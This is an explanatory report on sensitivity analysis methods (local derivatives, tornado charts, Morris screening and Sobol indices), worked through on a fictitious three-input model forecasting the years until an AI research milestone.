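# Sensitivity analysis of AI forecasts: local, Morris and Sobol methods

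## How a forecast model turns assumptions into a date

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. Engineers, hydrologists and epidemiologists apply it to models whose results depend on quantities nobody knows exactly, and forecasts of advanced AI use models of this kind. To estimate when AI systems will reach a milestone, such as doing AI research on their own, a forecaster has to assume how far present systems are from it, how quickly they improve, and whether that improvement will speed up. Different assumptions give different dates, and sensitivity analysis helps show which assumptions affect the date most.

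### Inputs, equations and output

The inputs of a forecast model (often called "parameters" or "factors") are the uncertain quantities it takes as given. For each one, the forecaster states an input distribution, which gives the values it could have and their probabilities. Equations then combine the inputs into an output. A large model can produce hundreds of numbers, but Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, advises analysts to pick the one quantity that answers the question they built the model for. Here that quantity is the number of years until a milestone.

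The analyst partly decides what counts as an input. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) use the word for anything the analyst allows to vary, and they point out that the analyst learns nothing about the importance of whatever stays fixed. If a forecaster enters a single growth rate for computing power and never changes it, the analysis won't show whether the forecast date depends heavily on that rate.

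AI forecasts often measure progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms need only a tenth of the operations to reach the same performance, its effective compute grows a hundredfold. Because the growth is so large, forecasters count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude.

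A second measure, the time horizon, describes what systems can do rather than what went into them. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A system with a time horizon of two hours at 50 percent success completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes. In a hypothetical case where the milestone needs a horizon of 128 hours and today's systems have a horizon of two hours, the gap is six doublings. At six months per doubling, the milestone is three years away. A forecast in effective compute also multiplies the remaining distance by the time each step takes.

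### A forecast with three inputs

The example that runs through the following sections has that form plus one complication. Its numbers are fictitious. They keep the arithmetic short and carry no information about when any real milestone will arrive. The number of years to the milestone, T, is

T = G × p × k

| Input | Meaning | Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Remaining gap, in orders of magnitude of effective compute | Uniform from 2 to 10 | 6 | 5.33 |
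| p | Years per order of magnitude | Uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.083 |
| k | Speed-up factor: 0.5 if AI-run research halves the time, 1 if it does not | 1 or 0.5, with equal chance | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

"Uniform" means that every value in the range is equally likely. The range for G is wide, from a hundredfold increase in effective compute (a gap of 2) to a ten-billion-fold increase (a gap of 10). The model's forecasts can range from half a year (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) to 15 years (10 × 1.5 × 1).

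The three inputs are assumed to be independent for convenience, so knowing one would not help the forecaster estimate the other two. In a real forecast, the pace of progress and the effect of AI-run research might well be correlated, since both depend on how much progress additional computation and research effort produce. Most sensitivity analyses assume independence anyway, largely because, as Saltelli and colleagues explain, samples of dependent inputs take more work to generate and the analysis needs many more of them.

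### Monte Carlo simulation

Someone with a pencil could work out the distribution of T exactly. Many models have too many inputs and too tangled a set of equations for that, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with inputs drawn at random. In each run the computer picks one value of every input from its distribution, puts the values through the equations and records the output. Four runs of the example might look like this:

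| Run | G | p | k | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 1 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Runs 2 and 3 start from nearly the same gap and end almost ten years apart. After several thousand runs, the recorded outputs form a distribution for T with a mean of 4.5 years. Half of the outputs fall below about 3.8 years, 80 percent lie between roughly 1.6 and 8.6, and about 6 percent lie beyond ten. The mean is higher than the median because the inputs are multiplied together, so the few runs in which all three are large give very large outputs, which pull the mean up.

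The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance between an output and the mean. When a model multiplies independent inputs, we can calculate the variance of the output exactly. The average of an input's square equals its squared mean plus its variance, which gives 41.33 for G, 1.083 for p and 0.625 for k. The product of these, 27.99, is the average of T². Subtracting the squared mean of T, 20.25, leaves a variance of about 7.74. Because this is in squared years, people generally quote its square root, the standard deviation, which is about 2.8 years.

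A simulation only approximates these values. The typical error in the simulated mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or about 0.28 years after 100 runs and 0.03 after 10,000. Running the model more often shrinks this error but not the standard deviation of 2.8 years, which comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about G, p and k.

Saltelli and colleagues report that working out the input distributions usually takes more time and money than any other step, including computation, especially when the distributions come from formal interviews with experts. This problem is probably severe for AI forecasts. Nobody can measure how much AI-run research will shorten the remaining path until it has done so, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, as with the 50 percent chance assigned to k in the example.

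### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

The simulation so far is an uncertainty analysis, which measures how wide a forecast's range is. Sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs responsible for that width. Saltelli and colleagues recommend doing both, usually starting with uncertainty analysis. They also warn against treating a wide result as a bad one, because a very uncertain assessment can still be good enough to distinguish one policy from another, and a fairly narrow one may not be.

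The width of a forecast's range isn't enough to tell a reader which assumptions make it wide. Two forecasters might both publish a range of 1.6 to 8.6 years. One is confident about how fast AI improves but has little idea how far it has to go. The other is confident about how far it has to go but unsure whether AI-run research will speed up progress. Different evidence would change each forecaster's mind, and a reader who sees only the ranges can't tell which evidence to look for.

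The simulation runs already contain some of the missing information. Plotting T against G for all the runs shows that T clearly tends to rise with G. The average forecast is 1.5 years among runs with a gap close to 2, and 7.5 years among runs with a gap close to 10. Scatterplots like this work well as an informal sensitivity analysis, but they become tedious with thirty inputs. Most formal measures are designed to condense what such a plot shows into a single number per input.

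Forecasters have a reason to keep the list of uncertain inputs short, because every addition may widen the forecast until it is useless. The econometrician Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, described a trade-off in which the range of assumptions has to be wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. The trade-off may be milder in practice, because practitioners tend to find that a few inputs create nearly all of the uncertainty. Adding other inputs makes the analysis more complete and widens the forecast only slightly, but only if the analysis already includes those few.

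Most of the methods in this report measure uncertainty by variance, but Saltelli notes that variance may be the wrong summary for someone interested in the tails of the distribution. In the example, the milestone has about a 17 percent chance of arriving within two years. A government preparing for an early arrival would care about that probability, and an input that matters a great deal for the variance might matter less for the probability.

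### Three families of method

Local methods change one input slightly, keep the others at their central values, and record how far the output moves. Morris screening also changes one input at a time, but does so from many randomly chosen starting points and averages the results. Sobol's variance-based methods vary all the inputs at once and divide the output's variance among the inputs and their combinations.

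Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) judge in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that the local approach still dominates in practically every discipline, although specialists have argued for decades that it covers too little of the range of possible inputs. Tarantola and colleagues trace the alternatives back to 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association that also works when the relation between two variables is not a straight line, and to Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. In the early 1970s Cukier and co-workers developed a method based on Fourier analysis, and its users were mainly chemists. In the 1980s computing became cheap enough for researchers to run complicated models repeatedly with random inputs.

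The two families of global methods in this report appeared within about a year of each other. In a Russian paper, *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol′ (1990) proved that a function of many variables can be split into a sum of pieces that each depend on one or more of the variables. He also gave a Monte Carlo algorithm for estimating how much each variable or group of variables matters. The English version followed in 1993, the date most authors cite. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) called the introduction of the indices "more or less evident." He considered the algorithm the breakthrough because it uses only the model's outputs, so an analyst can apply it even when the model's equations can't be analyzed mathematically.

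In 1991 the statistician Max Morris published *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, which deals with computer models that have a moderate to large number of inputs and are too complicated for mathematical analysis. His method is a preliminary step that finds the inputs with important effects, so that analysts can then concentrate on those. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, built on Sobol's indices by adding what is now called the total-order index, which includes both an input's effect alone and its effects in combination with other inputs.

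### Which input to study, and which to stop worrying about

Different methods can rank the same inputs differently, leaving an analyst unsure which ranking to believe. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues criticize the field for still being defined largely by method rather than purpose. To address this, Saltelli and colleagues propose deciding beforehand what "important" means. Two meanings cover much of what a forecaster needs.

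One concerns which input a forecaster should research if they could pay to discover the true value of only one. Saltelli defines the most important input as the one whose discovery would reduce the variance of the output most, assuming that every input costs the same to investigate. Since nobody knows the true value in advance, the choice has to rest on the average reduction over all the values the input might have, which the first-order index measures. The actual value may still increase the variance, as the three-factor example shows. If the forecaster learns that AI-run research will bring no speed-up, so that k is 1, the variance of T rises from 7.74 to 8.78, because the shorter forecasts have dropped out and the remaining ones are more spread out. If k turns out to be 0.5, the variance falls to 2.19. Learning k therefore narrows the forecast on average, but half the time it leaves the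 forecaster less certain of the date than before.

The other meaning concerns simplification. A model with forty inputs is hard to explain and check, so the forecaster would like to know which inputs could be fixed at any value in their range without noticeably changing the output. This calls for the total-order index, because an input can have little effect by itself and still matter in combination with others. An unchanged mean is not enough evidence that an input is safe to fix. If the forecaster replaces k by its average, 0.75, the mean of T stays at exactly 4.5 years, but the variance drops by more than a third, from 7.74 to 4.94, even though nobody has learned anything about AI-run research.

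## Local methods: changing one assumption at a time

In a local method, modellers start from a baseline, a single set of input values that usually represents their best guess. They change one input at a time and return to the baseline after each change. They can then summarise the results as one number per input in several ways. These measure slightly different things, so they can rank the same model's assumptions differently.

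### Derivatives and elasticities

The partial derivative of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone moves away from the baseline. For the three-factor example, T = G × p × k, the derivatives are

∂T/∂G = p × k  ∂T/∂p = G × k  ∂T/∂k = G × p

The derivatives equal 0.75, 4.5 and 6 at the means of the inputs (G = 6, p = 1, k = 0.75). If the gap is one order of magnitude wider than expected, the milestone comes 0.75 years, or nine months, later. When the equations are too complicated to differentiate by hand, a modeller can change each input in turn by a small step and divide the change in the output by the step size. This takes one run for the baseline and one more for each input, so four runs in the example. For very large models, such as those in oceanography and climate science, software can calculate all the derivatives together with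 roughly as much computation as four to six ordinary runs.

The derivative for G is in years per order of magnitude, while the one for k is in years per unit of k, and k can't move by a whole unit. The derivative for k is 6, eight times the one for G, but that doesn't mean k matters eight times as much. Changing the units can change the ranking. If the forecaster states p in months instead of years, its derivative falls from 4.5 to 0.375 and p drops from second place to last, although the forecast is the same.

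The elasticity removes the units. It is the percentage change in the output for a one percent change in the input:

elasticity of T with respect to x = (x / T) × ∂T/∂x

For G this gives (6 / 4.5) × 0.75 = 1. The result is also 1 for p and k, and would be at any other baseline, because raising one factor of a product by one percent raises the product by one percent. The elasticities therefore don't rank the three inputs, but they can be used to correct the forecast when one input is wrong. If a forecaster suspects that their estimate of the gap is 10 percent too low, the date should be 10 percent further away.

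Elasticities don't account for how wrong each estimate could be. The gap could be 67 percent above or below its mean, the years per order of magnitude 50 percent above or below, and the speed-up factor 33 percent. An assumption with a large elasticity can contribute almost nothing to the forecast's uncertainty if the forecaster knows its value well.

### Scaling by the standard deviation

To take this into account, we can multiply each derivative by the standard deviation (σ) of its input:

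scaled derivative = σ × ∂T/∂x

The scaled derivative measures how many years the forecast moves when an input moves by a typical amount. If T were a weighted sum of independent inputs, its variance would be exactly the sum of the squared scaled derivatives. For other models, the sum approximates the variance, and modellers use it to divide the uncertainty into shares.

| Input | Derivative at the means | Standard deviation | Scaled derivative (years) | Squared | Share |
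|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.75 | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 43% |
| p | 4.5 | 0.289 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 24% |
| k | 6 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 32% |

The gap now ranks first, the speed-up factor second and the pace of progress last. This matches the ranking from the Sobol indices, which serve as the standard of comparison later on.

### Tornado charts

A tornado chart shows how far each input could move the forecast across its whole range. The modeller sets one input to its lowest and then its highest value, with the others at the baseline, and draws a bar between the two outputs. The longest bar goes on top and the shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape. The length of a bar is the swing:

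swing = T(highest value of x) − T(lowest value of x)

Suppose the forecaster assumes by default that AI-run research brings no speed-up. The baseline is then G = 6, p = 1 and k = 1, and the forecast is six years.

| Input | T at the lowest value | T at the highest value | Swing (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| p | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| k | 3 | 6 | 3 |

k is clearly last on this chart but second by the scaled derivatives, for two reasons. First, the chart's baseline sets k at 1 instead of 0.75, which makes the effects of G and p a third larger, since k multiplies both, but leaves the effect of k itself unchanged. Second, a swing depends only on the ends of the range, whereas a standard deviation also depends on how likely the values in between are. G and p are spread evenly over their ranges, so their standard deviations are only 29 percent of the range. The speed-up factor k is always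 at one end or the other, so its standard deviation is half the range.

Neither change is enough by itself to move k out of last place:

| Baseline value of k | Measure | G | p | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swing | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Scaled derivative | 2.31 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | Swing | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | Scaled derivative | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

The bottom row is the most useful for explaining the forecast's variance, but its baseline is awkward. It sets k to 0.75, which the forecaster considers impossible because they believe k is either 0.5 or 1. A reader would probably find the tornado chart's baseline more natural, even though it understates the importance of k.

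The choice of baseline can also change which input has the largest swing. With a baseline gap of 10 instead of 6, and everything else as in the tornado chart, the swings become 8 years for G, 10 for p and 5 for k. Two forecasters could agree on the model and every range but still disagree about which assumption matters most, because their best guesses about the gap differ.

### What single changes miss

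An interaction is the part of the output's variation that arises only when two or more inputs vary together. One-at-a-time runs can't detect interactions because they never change two inputs together.

In the tornado chart, reducing the gap from 6 to 2 brings the milestone forward by four years, and reducing p from 1 to 0.5 brings it forward by three. With both changes, the model puts the milestone at 2 × 0.5 × 1, or one year after the forecast. Adding the two separate effects would bring it forward by seven years, to a year before the forecast was made. The effects don't add because halving the time per order of magnitude saves three years when there are six orders of magnitude to go, but only one year when there are two.

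More runs of the same kind wouldn't help. Consider a different forecast model:

T* = G + 6p + 6k − 12

Changing any one input from the baseline of G = 6, p = 1 and k = 1 gives the same result in T and T*, whatever the new value. The two models therefore have the same tornado chart and the same derivatives at the baseline, and a modeller who saw only one-at-a-time results could not tell which model produced them. The models disagree when several inputs change together. With all three inputs at their lowest values, T is half a year and T* is minus four years. With all three at their highest, T is 15 years and T* is 13.

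Single changes also understate the total range. The outputs in the tornado chart run from 2 to 10 years, but nearly a quarter of the forecasts in the Monte Carlo simulation fall outside that range. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) report in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that some papers use the lowest and highest results of one-at-a-time runs as their estimate of output uncertainty.

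The scaled derivatives also miss interactions, though the error is smaller here. Their squares add up to 6.94, while the true variance is 7.74. Interactions account for the missing 0.80, about a tenth of the total.

Local methods can also miss curved relationships. If an output depends on the square of an input's distance from its central value, the derivative at the centre is zero. The outputs at the two ends of the range are equal, so the swing is also zero, even though the output varies across the range. A modeller could discover this by trying more values of that one input, but couldn't discover an interaction that way.

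### The sphere in the cube

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offered modellers a geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis that they hoped would be "possibly definitive." If every input is rescaled to a range of length one, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of more fill a hypercube, the equivalent of a cube in more dimensions. With the baseline at the centre, changing one input moves the model at most half a unit, parallel to an edge. These runs can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, and they all lie within the sphere that just touches the faces.

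With n inputs, the sphere fills this share of the cube:

π^(n/2) / (2^n × Γ(n/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Number of inputs | Share of the cube inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 33 | about 2 parts in 10^16 |

The share falls so quickly because the corners move away from the centre as inputs are added, while the radius of the sphere stays at one half. A corner is 0.87 units from the centre with three inputs, 1.6 with ten and 2.9 with 33. With many inputs, nearly all combinations have several values well away from the baseline, and one-at-a-time runs never try them.

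The argument has also been used outside engineering, in cosmology. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) applies it to claims that the universe is finely tuned for life. People who make these claims typically imagine changing one physical constant while keeping the others fixed, although 31 parameters could vary together.

I would be careful with the exact percentages, though.

Even the sphere overstates the region that one-at-a-time analysis covers, since the runs lie only on a cross inside it. The smallest convex shape containing the cross fills a sixth of the cube with three inputs and less than three parts in ten million with ten. But any finite set of runs fills no volume, even if the points are chosen at random. The argument is therefore about where the runs are, and whether that matters depends on the model. For the additive model T*, runs on the cross give complete information, however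 many inputs it has. Saltelli (2016) compared neglecting the remaining 99.75 percent, in a model with ten inputs, to "total blindness" about what the model does when its inputs move freely. That seems too strong for a model whose inputs hardly interact, but a modeller who has made only one-at-a-time runs doesn't know whether theirs is such a model.

### How common the practice is

To find out how often published work changes one assumption at a time, Saltelli and colleagues searched the Scopus database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They found around 6,000 in 19 subject areas and took the twenty most-cited in each area, reasoning that these show common practice or better. Many papers appeared under several subjects, so this gave 324 in all. They discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one input in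 total, leaving 280.

Of these 280 papers, 34 percent changed one input at a time, 41 percent used a global method, and 25 percent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The reviewers consider changing one input at a time adequate when the model is linear, but only 7 percent of the papers clearly used a linear model, and 61 percent clearly used a nonlinear one.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 42 percent. Saltelli and colleagues' 2017 preprint pairs it with 58 percent for global methods. The two add up to 100 percent, so they leave out the unclear cases. The 42 percent also seems to count some papers more than once. It matches the subject-by-subject totals of 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, in which a paper tagged with three subjects appears three times. According to the conclusion, up to 65 percent of the papers used inadequate methods, or just over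 20 percent if every model of unclear type was linear. The 34 percent is the easiest of these figures to interpret. The reviewers are committed advocates of global methods, but they applied the label "global" fairly generously, giving it to any Monte Carlo analysis followed by a look at the scatterplots.

More than 70 percent of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 20 percent in business and 10 percent in pharmacology. In medicine, researchers often ran a full Monte Carlo simulation to measure the uncertainty and then drew a tornado chart to explain it. The reviewers suspect that these researchers didn't realize they could have plotted the output against each input using the runs they already had.

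Researchers probably prefer local methods largely out of habit and training, since they copy the methods they find in well-known papers. Leamer, who described the trade-off between credible assumptions and useful conclusions, also suggested that people avoid global methods because these show too plainly how uncertain the results are. Whoever commissioned the analysis may not want to see how wide the range is.

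### When single changes are good enough

One advantage of one-at-a-time analysis is that it needs few model runs. A tornado chart takes two runs per input plus one for the baseline, which is seven runs for three inputs and 67 for 33. The French atomic energy commission, CEA, describes the approach in the manual for its uncertainty software as very simple and light on computation, but warns that it doesn't explore nonlinear effects or combinations of inputs. If a model takes a day to run, the small number of runs may be reason enough to choose this method.

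Changing one input at a time also makes errors easier to trace. If a forecast jumps to the year 3000 after the modeller changes one number, they know where to start looking. A large response to an input that should be irrelevant may also point to a mistake in the code. Global methods probably find more errors, because they test combinations of inputs that nobody has tried, and Saltelli and colleagues say that a global analysis usually turns up a fault. But when a run with thirty altered inputs crashes, any of the thirty could be responsible.

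Readers of a forecast often want to know what happens if one particular assumption is wrong. Someone who doubts that AI-run research will speed anything up can see from the tornado chart that, without that speedup and with the other inputs at their baseline values, the milestone is six years away instead of three. Knowing that k accounts for a third of the variance doesn't answer that question, or even show whether a higher k makes the date earlier or later.

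Finally, local results are close to correct when a model is nearly additive over the ranges of its inputs, which is more likely when those ranges are narrow. If the forecaster could halve the standard deviation of all three inputs in the example, interactions would make up less than 3 percent of the variance, compared with about 10 percent now. But local results are least reliable when inputs are very uncertain, as they tend to be in AI forecasts. Some models also become additive on a different scale. The logarithm of T is the sum of the logarithms of G, p and k, so changing one input at a time describes it completely, but explaining the spread in years still requires accounting for interactions.

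A modeller can roughly check for interactions with one extra run that changes all the inputs together. In the example, moving each input separately from the tornado chart's baseline to its lowest value shortens the forecast by 4, 3 and 3 years, a total of 10. Moving them all together shortens it by only 5.5 years. A gap that large shows that the separate effects can't simply be added. A small gap would be weaker evidence that they can be, since interactions can cancel out at one combination of values and still be large at another.

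## Morris screening: many small changes from many starting points

How much one input matters depends on the values of the others. Reducing the gap from 6 to 2 saved four years in the tornado chart, but it saves only one year if p and k are both 0.5. Local methods measure the effect of a change once, from the baseline, while Morris's method measures it from many randomly chosen starting points. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* treats the results as a random sample. The average of these results shows how much the input matters, and their spread shows how much its effect depends on the starting point.

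### Building a trajectory

The modeller first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1:

x = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The modeller then sets up a grid by choosing a number of evenly spaced levels, L, for each input. With four levels, x can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the gap G can be 2, 4.67, 7.33 or 10. The speed-up factor k has only two possible values, so it gets two levels. Morris used the same number of levels for every input. *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range*, by Rutjens, Band and colleagues, adapts the procedure to mixtures of inputs like this one.

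Each change has a fixed size, usually

Δ = L / (2(L − 1))

The step is 2/3 for four levels and 1 for two, so the changes are often quite large rather than small. A step of 2/3 connects 0 with 2/3 and 1/3 with 1, so the runs visit every level equally often. With a step of 1/3, they would visit the two middle levels twice as often as the ends.

The computer then picks a random point on the grid and changes each input once, in random order, without going back to the start in between. The resulting sequence of runs is a trajectory. Here is one for the three-factor example:

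| Run | Change | G | p | k | T (years) | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 2 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.83 | |
| 2 | Raise p | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 for p |
| 3 | Raise G | 7.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 for G |
| 4 | Raise k | 7.33 | 1.5 | 1 | 11 | 5.5 for k |

The elementary effect of an input is the change in the output divided by the step:

EE = [T(x + Δ) − T(x)] / Δ

where only that one input moves. For G this is (5.5 − 1.5) / (2/3) = 6. Because the inputs run from 0 to 1, the unit is years per full range of the input. Some trajectories lower an input instead of raising it, and the modeller then still subtracts the output at the lower value from the output at the higher one.

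A second trajectory starts at G = 10, p = 1.17 and k = 1 and lowers G, p and k in that order. Their effects are 9.3, 4.7 and 1.2 respectively. The first trajectory made k look far more important than p, but this one makes p look far more important than k. One trajectory is not enough, so the modeller repeats the procedure from r random starting points.

### Averages that cancel

Morris summarised the r elementary effects of each input by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, added μ*, the mean of their absolute values:

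μ = average of EE  μ* = average of |EE|  σ = standard deviation of EE

The two averages differ when an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. Suppose x is the share of a developer's computing power that goes to experiments rather than to training its main model, and that too much or too little of either delays the milestone by

D = 3(x − ½)²

years. The delay is nine months at both extremes and zero in the middle. A four-level grid allows only two elementary effects. Going from 0 to 2/3 shortens the delay from 0.75 years to 0.083, an effect of −1. Going from 1/3 to 1 lengthens it by the same amount, an effect of +1. So μ is 0, and a modeller who looked only at μ would conclude that x doesn't matter. μ* is 1.

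Campolongo and colleagues show the same thing on a standard test function with twelve inputs, most of which have a μ of zero because their effects cancel out. Although μ* doesn't show the direction of an effect, computing μ as well takes no extra runs, so the modeller can report both. If μ and μ* are equal in size, the input moved the output in the same direction every time.

### Reading the plot

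Modellers usually plot each input as a point, with μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical. Inputs near the origin have little effect from any starting point. Inputs at the lower right have a large effect that hardly changes with the starting point, so the output depends on them almost linearly. Inputs high on the plot have an effect that varies a lot with the starting point. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) applies this classification to a flood model after only five trajectories. For one of the outputs, it places four inputs in the high-σ group because their σ is about as large as their μ*.

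*Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) gives rules of thumb for the ratio σ/μ*. If the ratio is at most 0.1, the output is nearly linear in the input. Between 0.1 and 1, raising the input always or almost always moves the output in the same direction. At 1 or more, the input interacts strongly with other inputs, or raising it increases the output in some cases and decreases it in others.

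A high σ can come from curvature or from an interaction between inputs, and σ alone can't be used to tell which. In the delay model, the cause is curvature, and σ is 1. Suppose instead that the delay equals x if some yes/no input is "yes" and −x if it is "no". The effects of x are again +1 and −1, so μ, μ* and σ are unchanged, but the output is now a straight line in x and the variation comes entirely from the interaction. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes σ as "one lumped measure" of both causes.

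If only one input in the model has a σ above zero, the cause must be curvature, because an interaction would give at least two inputs a σ above zero. This rarely helps in a model with thirty inputs, where ten might have a high σ and any two of them could be interacting.

Saltelli (2007), in *Screening active inputs in factor-rich models*, proposed a design that looks for these effects more directly by adding steps that change every input except one. With 15 inputs, one pass takes 36 runs, compared with 160 for ten Morris trajectories. The design saves runs only if four or fewer passes give results as good as those ten trajectories.

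### Screening the three-factor example

The grid for the example has only 32 points, so we can calculate the averages over all possible elementary effects instead of sampling them:

| Input | μ* | σ | σ/μ* | Standard deviation of rescaled input | Scaled μ* (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 6 | 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.289 | 1.73 |
| p | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.62 | 0.289 | 1.30 |
| k | 3 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

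The ratios correctly suggest that raising a given input always moves T in the same direction. They don't show that all of the variation comes from interactions, which we know only because the equation is a simple product.

Morris ranks p above k, while the scaled derivatives put k second, because elementary effects, like the swings in the tornado chart, don't account for probabilities. Multiplying μ* by the standard deviation of the rescaled input puts k second again. The results, 1.73, 1.30 and 1.50, are identical to the scaled derivatives because T is a straight line in each input, so its average slope equals its slope at the means. In a curved model the two could differ considerably. Morris adds nothing to the ranking in this example, but the large σ values show that the separate effects can't simply be added.

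The rescaling at the start matters more. If the modeller skips it and divides by steps in the original units, μ* only reproduces the unscaled derivatives, which reverses the order of the inputs. Rutjens and colleagues find that scaling by the range is essential for a correct ranking. Pujol also strongly recommends scaling in *morris*, the manual page for the method in the statistical language R.

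For inputs that aren't uniformly distributed, modellers often lay the grid over percentiles instead of values. With four percentile levels, this would raise k's μ* from 3 to 4.5, the same as p's. The value of k would be 0.5 at the lower two levels and 1 at the upper two, so a step of 2/3 would cover the whole jump. Percentile grids also need a cut-off for distributions with no highest value, such as the lognormal. Stopping at the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th makes the same input look more important.

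### The number of runs

A trajectory takes one run for its start and one for each input. With d inputs, the total is

r(d + 1)

Ten trajectories therefore take 90 runs for 8 inputs and 340 for 33. That is about five times as many as a tornado chart needs, but usually far fewer than estimating Sobol indices takes. Measuring every effect with its own pair of runs would take 660 runs for 33 inputs. Trajectories avoid almost half of these because most runs end one step and start the next.

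Campolongo and colleagues give 10 to 50 trajectories as typical, and Rutjens and colleagues give 4 to 20. Ten may be too few to separate inputs of similar importance. In the example, the typical sampling error after ten trajectories is σ/√10, or about 0.9 years for p and 0.6 years for k, and their true μ* values differ by only 1.5 years. If a forecast model runs in a second, 100 trajectories for 33 inputs take less than an hour, so there is little reason to stop at ten.

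For slow models, modellers have tried to get more information from each run. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and keep the ten or so that lie farthest apart, since these cover the input space better. But Rutjens and colleagues tested nine ways of generating trajectories on four functions and found that the spread of the points poorly predicted the accuracy of the ranking. Smaller steps usually helped more than wider spread. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive version that takes extra samples only for inputs that look unimportant, because a modeller might discard these by mistake.

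### How well μ* matches the total-order index

Campolongo and colleagues tested whether modellers who want to hold unimportant inputs constant can use μ* in place of the total-order index. On a function with 20 inputs, they compared μ* from 210 runs with total-order indices from 21,504 runs. Plotted against each other, the two measures didn't form a straight line, but inputs with a high μ* clearly tended to have a high total-order index too. On the function with twelve inputs, μ* also did well with only 130 runs.

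Their most convincing test used a chemical model of dimethyl sulphide, a gas from ocean plankton that may affect the climate. The model had 56 uncertain inputs and took one to five minutes per run, so the 570 runs for ten trajectories needed between ten hours and two days. The researchers then grouped the 14 lowest-ranked inputs and calculated the group's share of the variance, which was below 1 percent for all five outputs. This tested whether screening could identify inputs that can safely be ignored, using a model that wasn't designed as a test.

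Results from other fields are similar. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) compares Morris, Sobol and several other methods on three environmental models, with 6 to 13 inputs in the final analyses, and reports that the rankings generally agree closely. Herman, Kollat and colleagues recommend Morris's method for watershed models, many of which are too large for Sobol's method, in *Method of Morris effectively reduces the computational demands of global sensitivity analysis* (2013).

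The sizes of μ* are harder to interpret than the order. In one test with grouped inputs, Campolongo and colleagues found that the second group had 13 percent of the first group's μ* but only 1 percent of its total-order index. Variance depends on squared effects, so μ* makes weak inputs look stronger than they are. In another test, three groups had nearly equal indices of 0.44, 0.43 and 0.39, and μ* ranked the middle one last. I wouldn't worry much about that mistake, since a modeller would keep all three.

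There is less theory behind μ* than these tests might suggest. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, point out that Campolongo and colleagues offered no formal proof of a link with the total-order index. A proof does exist for a related measure, ν, the average of the squared derivative over the whole input space. For independent inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009) showed that

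total-order index ≤ ν / (π² × variance of the output)

If the right-hand side is 0.01, fixing the input can't remove more than 1 percent of the variance. But Sobol’ and Kucherenko warn against using ν to rank the inputs that do matter. An input that makes the output ripple quickly has steep derivatives and therefore a high ν, even if the ripples are too small to contribute much variance.

### When screening discards the wrong input

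The three-factor example contains a mistake of this kind. A forecaster who wanted to fix one input would choose k, which has the lowest μ*. But fixing k at its mean reduces the variance of T from 7.74 to 4.94, while fixing p at its mean reduces it only to 5.58. The better input to fix is p, which has the lowest scaled μ*.

Large steps can also miss an effect. Kucherenko and Iooss note that Morris can't properly account for effects on a scale much smaller than Δ. In an extreme case, an output equals 1 when x is 0 or 2/3, and 0 when x is 1/3 or 1. Every step of 2/3 then connects two equal outputs, so μ* and σ are both zero even though x changes the output completely. Forecast models probably never behave like this, but a model in which an assumption matters only within a narrow range could have the same problem. Smaller steps make this problem less likely.

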